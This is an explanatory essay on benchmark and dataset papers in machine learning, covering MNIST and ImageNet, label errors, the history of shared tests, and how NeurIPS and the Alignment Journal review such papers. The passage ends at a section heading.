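# Benchmark and Dataset Papers in Machine Learning: What They Contribute, What They Can Show, and Whether to Judge Them Apart from Theory

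## What a benchmark paper and a dataset paper are

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written. The resulting program is called a model. To find out whether one model does a task better than another, researchers give both the same test. A benchmark is a test that a research community shares for this purpose, and it consists of a task, a dataset with a test portion, and a metric.

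A benchmark paper's main contribution is a new benchmark. A dataset paper's main contribution is a body of data for training models, testing them, or both. Neither needs to contain a new method or a theorem. Researchers disagree about how much such papers add to scientific knowledge, and some conferences and journals review them separately or decline them.

### The parts of a benchmark

MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, has been a standard benchmark since the 1990s. The task is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in an image 28 pixels square. *The MNIST Database*, the web page from which LeCun, Cortes and Burges distributed the collection, divides the 70,000 labelled images into two sets. A model learns from the 60,000 images in the training set and is then scored on the other 10,000, the test set, which are kept out of training.

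The division guards against memorisation. A model that had stored its training images would get all of them right but might still fail on the next envelope. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states the rule: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

How the data is split between training and test sets also matters. MNIST's digits came from NIST, the US standards institute, which had taken its own training images from Census Bureau employees and its test images from high-school students, whose writing is harder to read. Keeping that split would have made results depend on which group a model was trained on and which it was tested on. LeCun, Cortes and Burges instead mixed the two sources equally in both sets and made sure that no writer's digits appeared in both.

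A metric turns a model's answers into a number. For MNIST it is the error rate, the share of test images that the model gets wrong, or equally the accuracy, the share it gets right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by this number, and LeCun kept one on his own site for several years. These are a few of its rows, with the errors also counted in images:

| Model | Reported | Test error | Images wrong, of 10,000 |
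|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 1998 | 12.0% | 1,200 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies the label of the most similar training images) | 1998 | 5.0% | 500 |
| Neural network with two layers | 1998 | 4.7% | 470 |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional neural network | 1998 | 0.95% | 95 |
| Committee of 35 convolutional networks | 2012 | 0.23% | 23 |

Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026). They misclassify only about 13 of the 10,000 test images, and most researchers now consider the dataset too easy to be useful.

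Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, count a dataset and metric as a benchmark only once researchers have adopted them as a shared basis for comparison. So a benchmark paper, strictly, proposes a benchmark, and other researchers decide whether it becomes one. Adoption tends to be informal. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe the usual course: a team chooses a dataset because it is convenient, the team's model becomes well known, and later teams have to use the same data to show that they have done better.

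### Four kinds of paper

Complaints about "benchmark papers" often treat several kinds of work as one. *The Pile*, published by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2020, is clearly a dataset paper. It describes 800 gigabytes of English text, from 22 sources, for training language models. *Datasets*, a chapter in an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, treats that purpose as exceptional, since the makers of most benchmark datasets do not intend them for training. *EMNIST* (2017), which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, is closer to the border between dataset and benchmark papers, because it comes with fixed training and test sets and other researchers could compete on it immediately.

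*Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) is an example of a benchmark paper. In practice, handwritten digits usually appear in longer numbers, such as ZIP codes, cheque amounts and appointment times, each written by one person. Wagstaff used the NIST records of who wrote which digit to assemble test numbers of this kind, and found that classifiers that do well on single digits can do poorly on them.

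The 1998 paper by LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner on LeNet-5 is a method paper. Like most method papers of its type, it reports scores on a dataset, in this case MNIST, as evidence for the network.

Other studies examine benchmarks already in use. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed the lost images from the NIST originals to test whether twenty-five years of experiments on the same 10,000 images had made results on them unreliable. A version of LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones. Published error rates were therefore somewhat too low, though the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

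### What a benchmark paper contains, and what in it could be false

Most benchmark papers begin by describing where their items came from and who labelled them. The photographs in ImageNet, the collection on which a neural network's win in 2012 helped start the deep learning boom, came from searches of sites such as Flickr for each category noun. ImageNet's makers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to judge whether each picture showed the thing named. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

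The paper then reports baseline scores, which are the results of existing models on the new test. These scores give later researchers results to improve on, and they show that the test is neither too easy nor too hard to be useful.

Datasets vary in how thoroughly they are documented. One proposal, *Datasheets for datasets*, asks creators to answer questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The makers of TIMIT, a speech dataset from the late 1980s, recorded that its 630 speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments, that 70% were men and that 26 were Black. These details help a reader judge whose speech a good score on TIMIT covers. By contrast, the published account of how MNIST's images were processed was two paragraphs long, and Yadav and Bottou needed several rounds of investigation to recover the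 rest.

Finally, someone has to host the data, so that everyone tests on the same copy. MNIST was four files on a web page.

Some parts of a benchmark or dataset paper cannot be true or false. The choice of task is one, since "name the digit" may be a dull problem or a useful one, but it cannot be untrue. A score also has no truth value without its dataset. *Datasets* gives the example of "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%", where the figure depends too heavily on which images one uses for the statement to be true or false. Naming the model and the dataset, as in "LeNet-5 misclassifies 0.95% of the MNIST test images", makes the score a claim that anyone with the files can check.

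Statements about a dataset's origin can contain ordinary errors. On the MNIST page, LeCun, Cortes and Burges give the number of student digits in the NIST source as 58,527, but Yadav and Bottou counted 58,646. The page also describes the first 5,000 test images as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction shows the reverse, with the students' digits first and the Census employees' after them. The writer numbers they recovered do support the MNIST makers' statement that no student's digits appear in both the training and test sets. Student writers 2100 to 2349 are in the training set, and 2350 to 2599 are in the test set.

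Papers also claim, usually without stating it, that their labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets, then had five people review each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the two largest datasets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five reviewers agreed with it. They found 2,916 wrong labels among the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers commonly use as a test set, close to 6%, and estimated an average of at least 3.3% over the ten datasets. MNIST had the lowest error rate, with 15 wrong labels in 10,000. But the best current models make only about 13 errors on MNIST, and a model with 13 errors must be giving the recorded answer on at least two images where the reviewers rejected it.

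Comparisons with human performance deserve the same suspicion. For years researchers quoted a human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, and in 2015 one group used that figure to claim that its model had surpassed human performance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces the figure to a single annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second annotator, with less practice, had an error rate of 12%. A later, more careful study found that only models from 2020 matched the strongest human labeller.

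The largest claim in a benchmark paper is usually about what the test measures. A paper may present its items as a test of reading, reasoning, or vision in general, and that claim can be false even if every label is right and every baseline reproduces. It is also the hardest of the paper's claims to check. Raji and colleagues think no finite dataset could support a claim to measure "general" ability.

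### Where the practice came from

In the late 1950s several American laboratories had methods for reading handwritten characters by machine, and each had tested its method on its own samples. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky worked on the problem at Bell Labs. Highleyman (2017) recalls in *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* that the company wanted a machine to read operators' handwritten tickets for long-distance calls. The two researchers asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, scanned each of the 1,800 characters into a 12-by-12 grid of black or white cells, and put the grids on punch cards. Nagy (2010), in *Document Systems Analysis*, dates their paper to a conference in March 1959.

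Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran it on their own characters, it got only 19.6%. Bledsoe asked for the cards, trained on the characters of 40 writers and tested on those of the other ten, and still got about 60% wrong. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first split of this kind. Chao Kong Chow, at another company, then used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%, a result that anyone could compare directly with Bledsoe's.

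In 1963 Highleyman offered a copy of the data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Probably fewer than twenty copies went out.

The practice became an institution because of research funding. AI researchers in the 1960s had promised a great deal to DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers did not deliver results on that scale, funding collapsed in the 1970s, and officials had no agreed way to tell whether anyone had made progress. When DARPA returned to speech research in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne made shared tests a condition of funding. This arrangement, called the common task framework, has public labelled training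 data, competitors who all work on the same task, and a referee who scores their entries on data they have not seen. NIST was the referee. Raji and colleagues give part of the credit to Fred Jelinek at IBM, who had been pushing the idea since the mid-1980s.

A talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) says the scheme began as a protection against fraud. Kenneth Church, a language researcher, later called it "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Some of the researchers disliked it, and one compared it to being back in first grade. But people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because with a fixed test they could see at once whether a change had helped.

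### Two senses of "understanding"

Arguments about benchmark papers use the word "understanding" for two different things. One is what a model understands of its task, as in the name of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a well-known set of English-language tests. The evidence for this kind of understanding is the model's behaviour. Its score is some evidence, but stronger evidence is whether its answers stay right when the test items change in ways that should make no difference to something with the ability. Wagstaff's multi-digit numbers are a small example of such a change.

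The other is researchers' understanding of why a model succeeds, where it will fail, and which part of it accounts for its performance. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, had this sense in mind when he complained that publications report "better and better numbers, but less and less insight". Evidence of understanding comes from explanations whose predictions hold, and from experiments that vary one thing at a time. In the 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt tested his perceptron, an early neural network, on just two characters, E and X, in many rotated and altered versions, because inputs he controlled made the machine's behaviour easier to follow. Work on a benchmark can supply such evidence too. Yadav and Bottou discovered that a rounding error had left MNIST's digits half a pixel off centre, and that a network trained on properly centred digits does substantially worse on the official test. Researchers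 learned something about what the scores depend on, though the discovery made no model more capable.

A classifier can be accurate without being easy to explain, or the reverse. The linear classifier at the top of the MNIST table uses fixed weights to compute a weighted sum of an image's pixels for each digit, then picks the digit with the largest sum. This method is easy to follow, but it gets 1,200 images wrong. The committee of 35 networks gets 23 wrong, but its answers have no comparably short explanation.

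## How conferences and journals treat them

Editors disagree about whether a new benchmark or dataset is enough for a paper. The Alignment Journal, which announced its scope in 2026, declines such papers without review. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has run a separate track for them since 2021 and accepted 460 in 2024.

### The Alignment Journal's rules

The Alignment Journal publishes research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. Its editors focus mainly on future systems more capable than people, so they prefer work that does not depend on how today's models are built.

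Conferences and journals judge papers mainly on correctness, insight and value. Correctness requires valid proofs, rigorous methods, and caveats stated as prominently as their seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary. Empirical results lose credibility if other researchers would struggle to reproduce them.

Insight means an advance in researchers' "principled understanding of intelligent systems". The editors say that a better benchmark score does not generally imply insight by itself, but they allow that the statistical behaviour of models can reveal something about what goes on inside them. A paper need not be strictly new, and a good synthesis of existing work can qualify.

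The value criterion is unusually demanding. A paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at that moment. The editors think papers that might someday be useful to someone belong on preprint servers or in venues that check only correctness. Many benchmark papers would struggle to meet this criterion, whatever their quality, because a benchmark's value depends largely on whether other researchers later adopt it.

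Under the editors' deletion criterion, each paper should also make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Their examples include an impossibility result, a theorem, a formal framework, and a conceptual argument precise enough that it could turn out to be wrong. LeNet-5's error rate on MNIST clearly fails, since there is no result without the network or the dataset. But the criterion applies to a claim's significance, not to the evidence for it. Yadav and Bottou worked entirely on MNIST, yet people who have never used MNIST may care that the ranking of models barely changed on fresh test images. An editor could reasonably argue either way about whether a paper like theirs meets the criterion.

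The editors turn away work that fails these tests before it reaches reviewers, and they list seven common cases. One is "benchmark and dataset papers". Others are surveys without deep synthesis, position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, attack and defence results that ignore theory, and unprincipled training techniques supported mainly by their performance. The last two are reports of what someone found inside a model, unless the paper makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish, and evaluations of what a model can do or tends to do, unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance.

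The entry for benchmark and dataset papers has no "unless" clause. Taken literally, the entries mean that a theoretical advance could make an evaluation paper acceptable, but not a benchmark paper. However, the editors present the entries as examples of work that fails their criteria, so they would probably treat a paper that built a dataset to establish a general claim as a paper about the claim.

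The journal accepts empirical work that supports or challenges a claim of the required kind, and its editors invite rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. They would like more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published findings. They also encourage authors to deposit their data and code, so an accepted paper may well come with a new dataset.

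When the editors announced these rules, they were taking papers by invitation only and planned to open submissions in October 2026. The journal had no record of decisions at that point, whereas NeurIPS has a long one.

### A separate track at NeurIPS

Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the conferences where machine learning researchers most want to publish. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reported that in recent years the conference's main track had accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on proposing new datasets, and only about ten a year that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets.

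They blamed incentives first. Most of the conference's researchers design algorithms, and a record score on one of a few popular datasets helps get an algorithm paper accepted. Tests on less familiar data from real applications are harder to publish. Researchers therefore use whatever data is convenient, including toy problems and biased collections, and their results may be misleading.

Vanschoren and Yeung also thought that the reviewing rules suited algorithms better than data. NeurIPS used double-blind review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote a paper and authors do not know who reviewed it. A dataset often cannot be made anonymous, because the website that hosts it or the institution that collected it reveals the authors. Datasets also need checks that algorithms do not, such as whether the authors described how they collected the data, whether it is biased, and whether it will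 still be available in a few years.

The organisers called the new track an "incubator" and gave it its own criteria. Review was single-blind, meaning that reviewers could see the authors' names. Authors had to explain how they had collected and organised their data, what it contained, how to use it ethically, and who would maintain it. The organisers also invited audits of existing datasets, and accounts of good data collection even when the authors could not share the data.

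The datasets and benchmarks track soon became an ordinary part of NeurIPS. Its papers appeared in separate proceedings in 2021, but in 2022 they joined the main track's papers in the same volume and poster sessions (NeurIPS, 2022). About half of the track's accepted papers that year introduced datasets and half introduced benchmarks. In the 2023 call for papers, the stated aim was review as stringent as the main conference's, "yet better suited to datasets and benchmarks" (NeurIPS, 2023).

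In 2023, the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track had its own awards, which went to ClimSim, a dataset of 5.7 billion input-output pairs from climate simulations, and DecodingTrust, a benchmark that tests the trustworthiness of GPT models (NeurIPS, 2023). In 2025, a single committee process covered both that track and the main track, and one of the four best papers came from datasets and benchmarks (NeurIPS, 2025).

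Submissions grew quickly:

| Year | Submitted to the track | Accepted | Track acceptance rate | Main track acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | see below |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 25.8% |

Authors submitted 1,995 papers in 2025, only about 10% more than the year before. Submissions had roughly doubled in each of the previous two years. The main track's acceptance rate for 2022 is uncertain, because the following year's fact sheet gives it as 20% but also lists 2,905 papers accepted out of 9,634, which would be 30%. Both figures are below the datasets and benchmarks track's 36.5%.

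The falling acceptance rate was partly deliberate. In NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), the chairs describe two successive years of work to align the track's standards with the main track's. They regard the two tracks' nearly equal acceptance rates in 2024 as an early step. In 2025 they recruited reviewers jointly with the main track and adopted most of its procedures.

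They also tightened the rules for data, requiring authors to put new datasets on a lasting public site and describe them in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explained in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that they wanted good datasets to receive both recognition and scrutiny, since algorithms usually get most of the attention.

### Why reviewers struggle to rank them

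Reviewers in this track tend to give higher scores than reviewers in the main track, and their scores vary less. The chairs suggest two causes. First, a dataset is less likely than a method to be "technically incorrect" in some fundamental way, so fewer papers fail outright. Second, a dataset's merit is largely a matter of judgement. A dataset that fills a gap in a small research area may be worth as much as one aimed at a famous problem, and reviewers can't determine from the papers alone how the two compare.

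As a result, two papers with the same average score could have very different strengths, so the chairs asked senior area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, to rank the papers in their group. For any ranked paper below the track's average score of 4.25, the senior area chair had to write a detailed account of its merits. The chairs had also used rankings in 2024, but senior area chairs defended those in live meetings and without a standard form.

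The chairs' point about technical correctness needs qualifying, because some of the high scores may reflect light checking. Datasets do contain errors, such as ImageNet's wrong labels, but a reviewer often has to open the data to find them. In a NeurIPS survey after the 2025 round, 11% of the reviewers who replied said they had judged a paper without directly inspecting its dataset. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers answered, and the true share is higher if conscientious reviewers are also more likely to answer surveys.

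Of the 851 authors who replied to the same survey, 58% agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% thought reviews needed to improve. The dissatisfied authors complained that reviewers took little part in the discussion after authors had responded, that some feedback was AI-generated, and that reviewers cared more about novel methods than about real-world impact. That last complaint resembles one that Vanschoren and Yeung made about the main track four years earlier, so a separate track does not by itself change what reviewers value.

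In the organisers' view, the track still lacks shared ways to assess how well a dataset covers its subject, how representative it is, and what is new about it. An algorithm paper can show improved performance, but the impact of a dataset or benchmark depends on the research it later makes possible. The organisers also found too few reviewers with the right expertise. A medical benchmark, for example, needs someone who knows medicine as well as someone who knows machine learning.

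### From "Datasets and Benchmarks" to "Evaluations and Datasets"

In 2026 the organisers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. Joaquin Vanschoren, who had helped to found it, was one of the chairs. NeurIPS (2026) defined evaluation as all the processes, practices, tools and resources that researchers use to make claims about AI systems. These include benchmarks, user studies, audits, simulators, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The organisers said they made the change because many scientific disagreements now come down to how researchers tested their models.

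Authors must now say which claims about models their data or benchmark can support, what assumptions those claims depend on, and what limits them. Releasing a large dataset without explaining what problem it addresses or how to assess models that use it is no longer enough. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that "Datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own".

Training data remains eligible only if authors name the tasks and metrics it should improve and demonstrate the improvement. In answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) rules out papers that merely describe a dataset's "potential". A collection of text like The Pile would therefore need results from models trained on it.

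Reviewers of a benchmark paper should ask whether another team could run the benchmark from the description, and whether it fills a real gap or allows reliable comparison between methods. They should also check whether the authors have dealt with saturation, when a test can no longer separate the best models, and overfitting, when models become fitted to one test. The paper does not have to beat an earlier result. A study that shows why an existing benchmark fails is as welcome as a new benchmark, and negative results count if they are rigorously supported.

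The track also reversed its policy on anonymity. Until 2025 its reviewers could know who the authors were. NeurIPS (2026) made double-blind review the default in its call for papers, on the grounds that the track now covers much more than datasets. Authors can still choose single-blind review if their paper centres on a dataset that they cannot make anonymous for scientific or ethical reasons. This exception does not apply to benchmark papers, but authors whose benchmark builds on existing public code need only hide their identity as well as they can.

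Authors must release their code when they submit if the paper's main contribution is something for other people to run, such as a test suite or a data generator. A paper that contributes a conceptual or statistical analysis may omit its code if it gives enough detail for a reviewer to judge the claims.

Authors also have to choose the right track. The 2024 NeurIPS call for papers still let them submit a dataset or benchmark to the main conference, under its usual review. Under the 2026 rules, they must choose by the paper's main contribution. They cannot change tracks after submitting, and the organisers may reject a paper without review if it is irrelevant to the track.

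The organisers give examples of papers that belong in each track. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet belongs in Evaluations and Datasets. A 2016 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, which proves that a risk score cannot satisfy several fairness criteria at once, belongs in the main track because its negative result is theoretical. *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2011 paper by Dwork and colleagues, also relies heavily on theory, but it belongs in Evaluations and Datasets because its main contribution is a new measure of fairness.

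The NeurIPS track accepts papers that are mainly about how to measure a system, including formal work on metrics, so it does not separate theory from experiment. The Alignment Journal's deletion criterion divides the same papers differently. Dwork and colleagues' paper would pass because a formal definition of fairness does not depend on any particular dataset. Kleinberg and colleagues' paper would also pass, and only the ImageNet paper would fail.

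Some earlier papers would also have been hard to place. In 2023 one of the two outstanding papers in the main track was *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. Other researchers had reported that language models suddenly acquire certain abilities once they are large enough. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness came from the metric, because a smoother metric shows steady improvement on the same model outputs. By the 2026 definition, this is largely a paper about evaluation.

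### Journals that take benchmark papers

Some other journals, such as Nature's *Scientific Data*, also publish descriptions of datasets, but Vanschoren and Yeung found that these journals tend to focus on the data and pay less attention to its use in machine learning.

The journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* offers a closer contrast with the Alignment Journal. It covers work that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In its *Special Call for Neurosymbolic Benchmark Papers*, due in May 2026, the editors asked for papers of up to about 12 pages on new benchmarks. They were also open to benchmarks that outside groups had already adopted, if these had led to new scientific results.

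Their criteria are relevance and novelty, clarity, usefulness, and the quality of the data and metrics. Evidence of quality can include human performance, agreement between human annotators, or measures of item diversity. The paper also has to justify the benchmark's design theoretically, say which property of a system it tests, and use it to compare existing systems to address a clear research question or hypothesis.

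The editors of both journals care about theory. At *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* they want theory behind the design of the test, which can still be the main contribution, while at the Alignment Journal the main contribution has to be the general claim.

General machine learning journals also publish evaluation work. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Bommasani and colleagues, which rates AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. NeurIPS (2026) chose it as one of 88 journal papers to be presented at that December's conference. The index scores companies instead of models, so it is not strictly a benchmark, but it also contributes a way of measuring something.

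### Are such papers often rejected?

People often complain that benchmark and dataset papers are hard to publish because reviewers reject them. This is plausible for NeurIPS before 2021, but hard to confirm because the organisers' figures cover only accepted papers, not submissions. NeurIPS accepted fewer than five dataset papers a year. Reviewers may have rejected most of those submitted, or authors may have expected rejection and sent their work elsewhere. Vanschoren and Yeung's explanation allows for both, citing reviewing rules that suited such papers badly and too little incentive to write them.

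Before the separate track, the conference accepted roughly 15 dataset and benchmark papers a year. In its second year, the track received 447 submissions and accepted 163. The increase suggests that discouragement had mattered a great deal, and that researchers were able and willing to do this work once they had a suitable place to submit it.

The complaint is wrong about the track itself in 2022 and 2023, when its acceptance rate was higher than the main track's. In 2024 its rate was half a percentage point lower, a difference of about nine papers out of 1,820. Reviewers rejected three-quarters of the track's submissions that year, so its papers were often rejected, but papers on algorithms and theory were rejected about as often.

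Acceptance rates do not show that the two tracks had the same standard. The datasets and benchmarks track's higher rate in 2023 could mean that its reviewers were more lenient or that its submissions were better. The chairs' efforts to tighten the process suggest that they thought standards could be higher, though they do not say that earlier reviewers had been too lenient.

Under the Alignment Journal's rules, the complaint is valid grounds for rejection. But no reviewer there has checked whether the labels are right, the baselines reproduce, or the test measures what its makers say it does, so the rejection is not evidence either way. The authors could send the same paper unchanged to the NeurIPS track and have a reasonable chance of acceptance. If NeurIPS reviewers had rejected it for careless data collection, the data would still be flawed wherever the authors sent it next.

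Since 2026 the NeurIPS track has also had grounds for rejection that are harder to classify. A paper can be rejected before review if it has no valid Croissant file, however good its data. A carefully collected dataset may now fall outside the track's scope if its authors never explain what it could show about a model. The organisers treat the missing explanation as a reason not to review the paper, but it is also a weakness in the research, which the authors can often fix without collecting new data.

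## What counts as insight, and whether a benchmark can supply it

The Alignment Journal's editors want insight from every paper, and the NeurIPS organisers want authors to explain what their data can show. A paper can give its readers a record of what happened in an experiment, a prediction of what will happen in the next one, or an explanation of why. LeNet-5's 95 errors on the MNIST test images are a record of what happened. One prediction is that the network will also misread about 1% of new digits from similar writers, which Yadav and Bottou roughly confirmed when they recovered MNIST's lost test images. An explanation would identify the part of the network responsible for the low error rate, so that an engineer would know what to keep when building a different one.

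Of the three, only the explanation is insight in the sense of understanding why systems behave as they do, but it isn't always the most useful. A bank that reads cheques by machine needs to know the error rate and may not care what causes the errors. Researchers often want to infer the cause from the scores, and they have argued for decades about whether test data lets them do so.

### Prediction without explanation

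The best-known account of the gap between prediction and understanding is Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which pictured nature as a black box that turns measurements into outcomes. An analyst may want to predict the outcomes or to learn how the box connects them to the measurements, which Breiman called information. Most statisticians (98%, by his estimate) assumed an equation for the inside of the box and fitted it to the data. A small minority, many of them in other fields, treated the inside as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted well on test data.

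Breiman had worked the way the minority did. He built a decision tree for the US Environmental Protection Agency, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that used a compound's mass spectrum to predict whether the compound contained chlorine. He trained the tree on 25,000 compounds, and it was 95% accurate on 5,000 others.

Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from an assumed equation are about the equation, not about nature. In one study, a university statistician looked for sex discrimination in faculty salaries by fitting a linear equation that predicted salary from gender and 25 other variables, such as publications and teaching record. The gender term was statistically significant, and people accepted this "as gospel". Breiman thought they should first have asked whether the data could answer the question and whether the study needed such an equation.

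Accurate prediction does not show which explanation is right either. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30 for a linear equation, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. Read as explanations, they would give three different accounts of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, which a leaderboard would show as tied.

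The most accurate methods also tend to be the hardest to interpret. On images of handwritten ZIP code digits, a single decision tree misclassified 17.1% of the test images, while a forest, in which many trees vote, misclassified 6.2%. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised finding an accurate predictor first and then trying to understand why it works.

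In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) concluded that Breiman had contrasted two ways of describing data, one interpretable and one not. Breiman did not tell analysts how to find out how nature works or what a policy would change. Bradley Efron had made a similar objection in 2001, writing that prediction alone is "only occasionally sufficient". Pearl was happy to leave prediction to opaque algorithms, as long as a separate causal model guided them. But he held that nobody can answer a question about an intervention without experimental data, or assumptions that stand in for it.

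A leaderboard is weak evidence about causes by Pearl's standard. It records observations of finished systems that differ in many ways, and the ranking does not show which difference mattered. Machine learning researchers have a large advantage over people who study ozone or salaries, because they can intervene on a program by editing it and running it again.

### Competitive and scientific testing

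Researchers who tested algorithms in the 1990s made little use of that advantage. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, compared their experiments to track meets. An investigator would race a new algorithm against established ones on a standard set of problems and publish if it won. This competitive testing, as Hooker called it, shows which algorithm is faster but not why, because each team packs in every improvement it can think of. Hooker thought researchers learned most while tinkering with a design, but they did that informally and published only the competition results. He imagined structural engineers who learned their subject only by entering complete bridges in competitions. They would get only a few experiments a year and learn very little from each.

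In what he called scientific testing, a researcher guesses why an algorithm works, then varies one thing to check the guess. His example is the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether the variables in a list of logical formulas can be set to true or false so that every formula is true. A common method sets one variable to true, simplifies the remaining formulas, and repeats until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it backs up and tries false. The speed of the search seems to depend heavily on the branching rule, which determines the variable to try next.

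Hooker and a colleague wanted to know why some branching rules are better than others. Good rules might lead to smaller problems that are more likely to have a solution, or they might simplify the formulas as much as possible. They modeled both explanations mathematically, worked out which rules should do best under each, and ran the rules in programs. The results "soundly refuted" the predictions of the first explanation and were consistent with those of the second. Because the programs left out the other known speed-ups, their best times were slower than some already published, and Hooker remarked that the study contributed nothing by the field's usual standards.

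He also distrusted standard problem sets for this kind of work, because their problems differ in so many ways that it's rarely clear why some are harder. He preferred to generate problems according to a plan. An experimenter who suspects that size, density and the existence of a solution all matter could choose three sizes and three densities, with solvable and unsolvable problems at each, and generate a batch for all 18 combinations. Comparing batches that differ only in density then shows the effect of density. The problems don't have to resemble real ones, and usually won't.

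Without that control, a pattern may hold in one body of data and fail in the next. Several researchers had noticed that random satisfiability problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is close to a critical value, but practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty. Hooker suspected that practical problems contain structures that random generation almost never produces. The ratio predicted difficulty fairly well for random problems but did not explain it, so it was of little help with practical ones.

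Hooker concluded that benchmarks suit development, which aims to produce a fast finished program, while research needs controlled experiments. But a benchmark can also be used in a controlled experiment, as when a researcher compares two versions of a network on MNIST that differ in only one component. A standard test set helps much less in finding out which features of the problems matter, because its makers seldom varied those features one at a time.

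### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi of Google made a similar complaint in December 2017 at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, where he and Ben Recht had won the Test of Time award for a paper on a method called random features. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had "become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that researchers were relying on more and more tricks that work well in practice but that they understand very poorly. The post's author, a cryptography teacher, often compares cryptography before Shannon, Diffie and Hellman to alchemy too.

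In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong. He agreed that researchers need to understand their methods better, but said that inventing methods is also a goal and that inventions have almost always preceded the theory. People had telescopes before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance.

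LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. In his account, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because there was no guarantee that training would converge on a good solution. They used methods they could prove things about instead, which he compared to searching for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

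Support vector machines, which were among the methods that displaced neural networks, grew out of Vladimir Vapnik's theoretical work, so in this case the theory came first. They also scored well. In Breiman's figures from that period, a support vector machine had a 4.1% error on the ZIP code digits, against 5.1% for a neural network designed specially for that data. Researchers may have switched because of the scores as much as the proofs. Even so, LeCun was right that a field which insisted on guarantees would have excluded neural networks, and that this would have been a very serious mistake.

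The two sides were closer than the insults suggest, because researchers can explain a good deal without a theorem. At a conference the next year, according to the news article *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed that researchers delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results. The deletions, known as ablations, are Hooker's controlled experiment applied to machine learning. Also in 2018, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that many papers do not identify the source of a gain. For example, a team might credit a new network design with an improvement that came mostly from careful tuning. The reported score would be correct, but later researchers would copy the design instead of the tuning.

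### The Fields medallists' declaration

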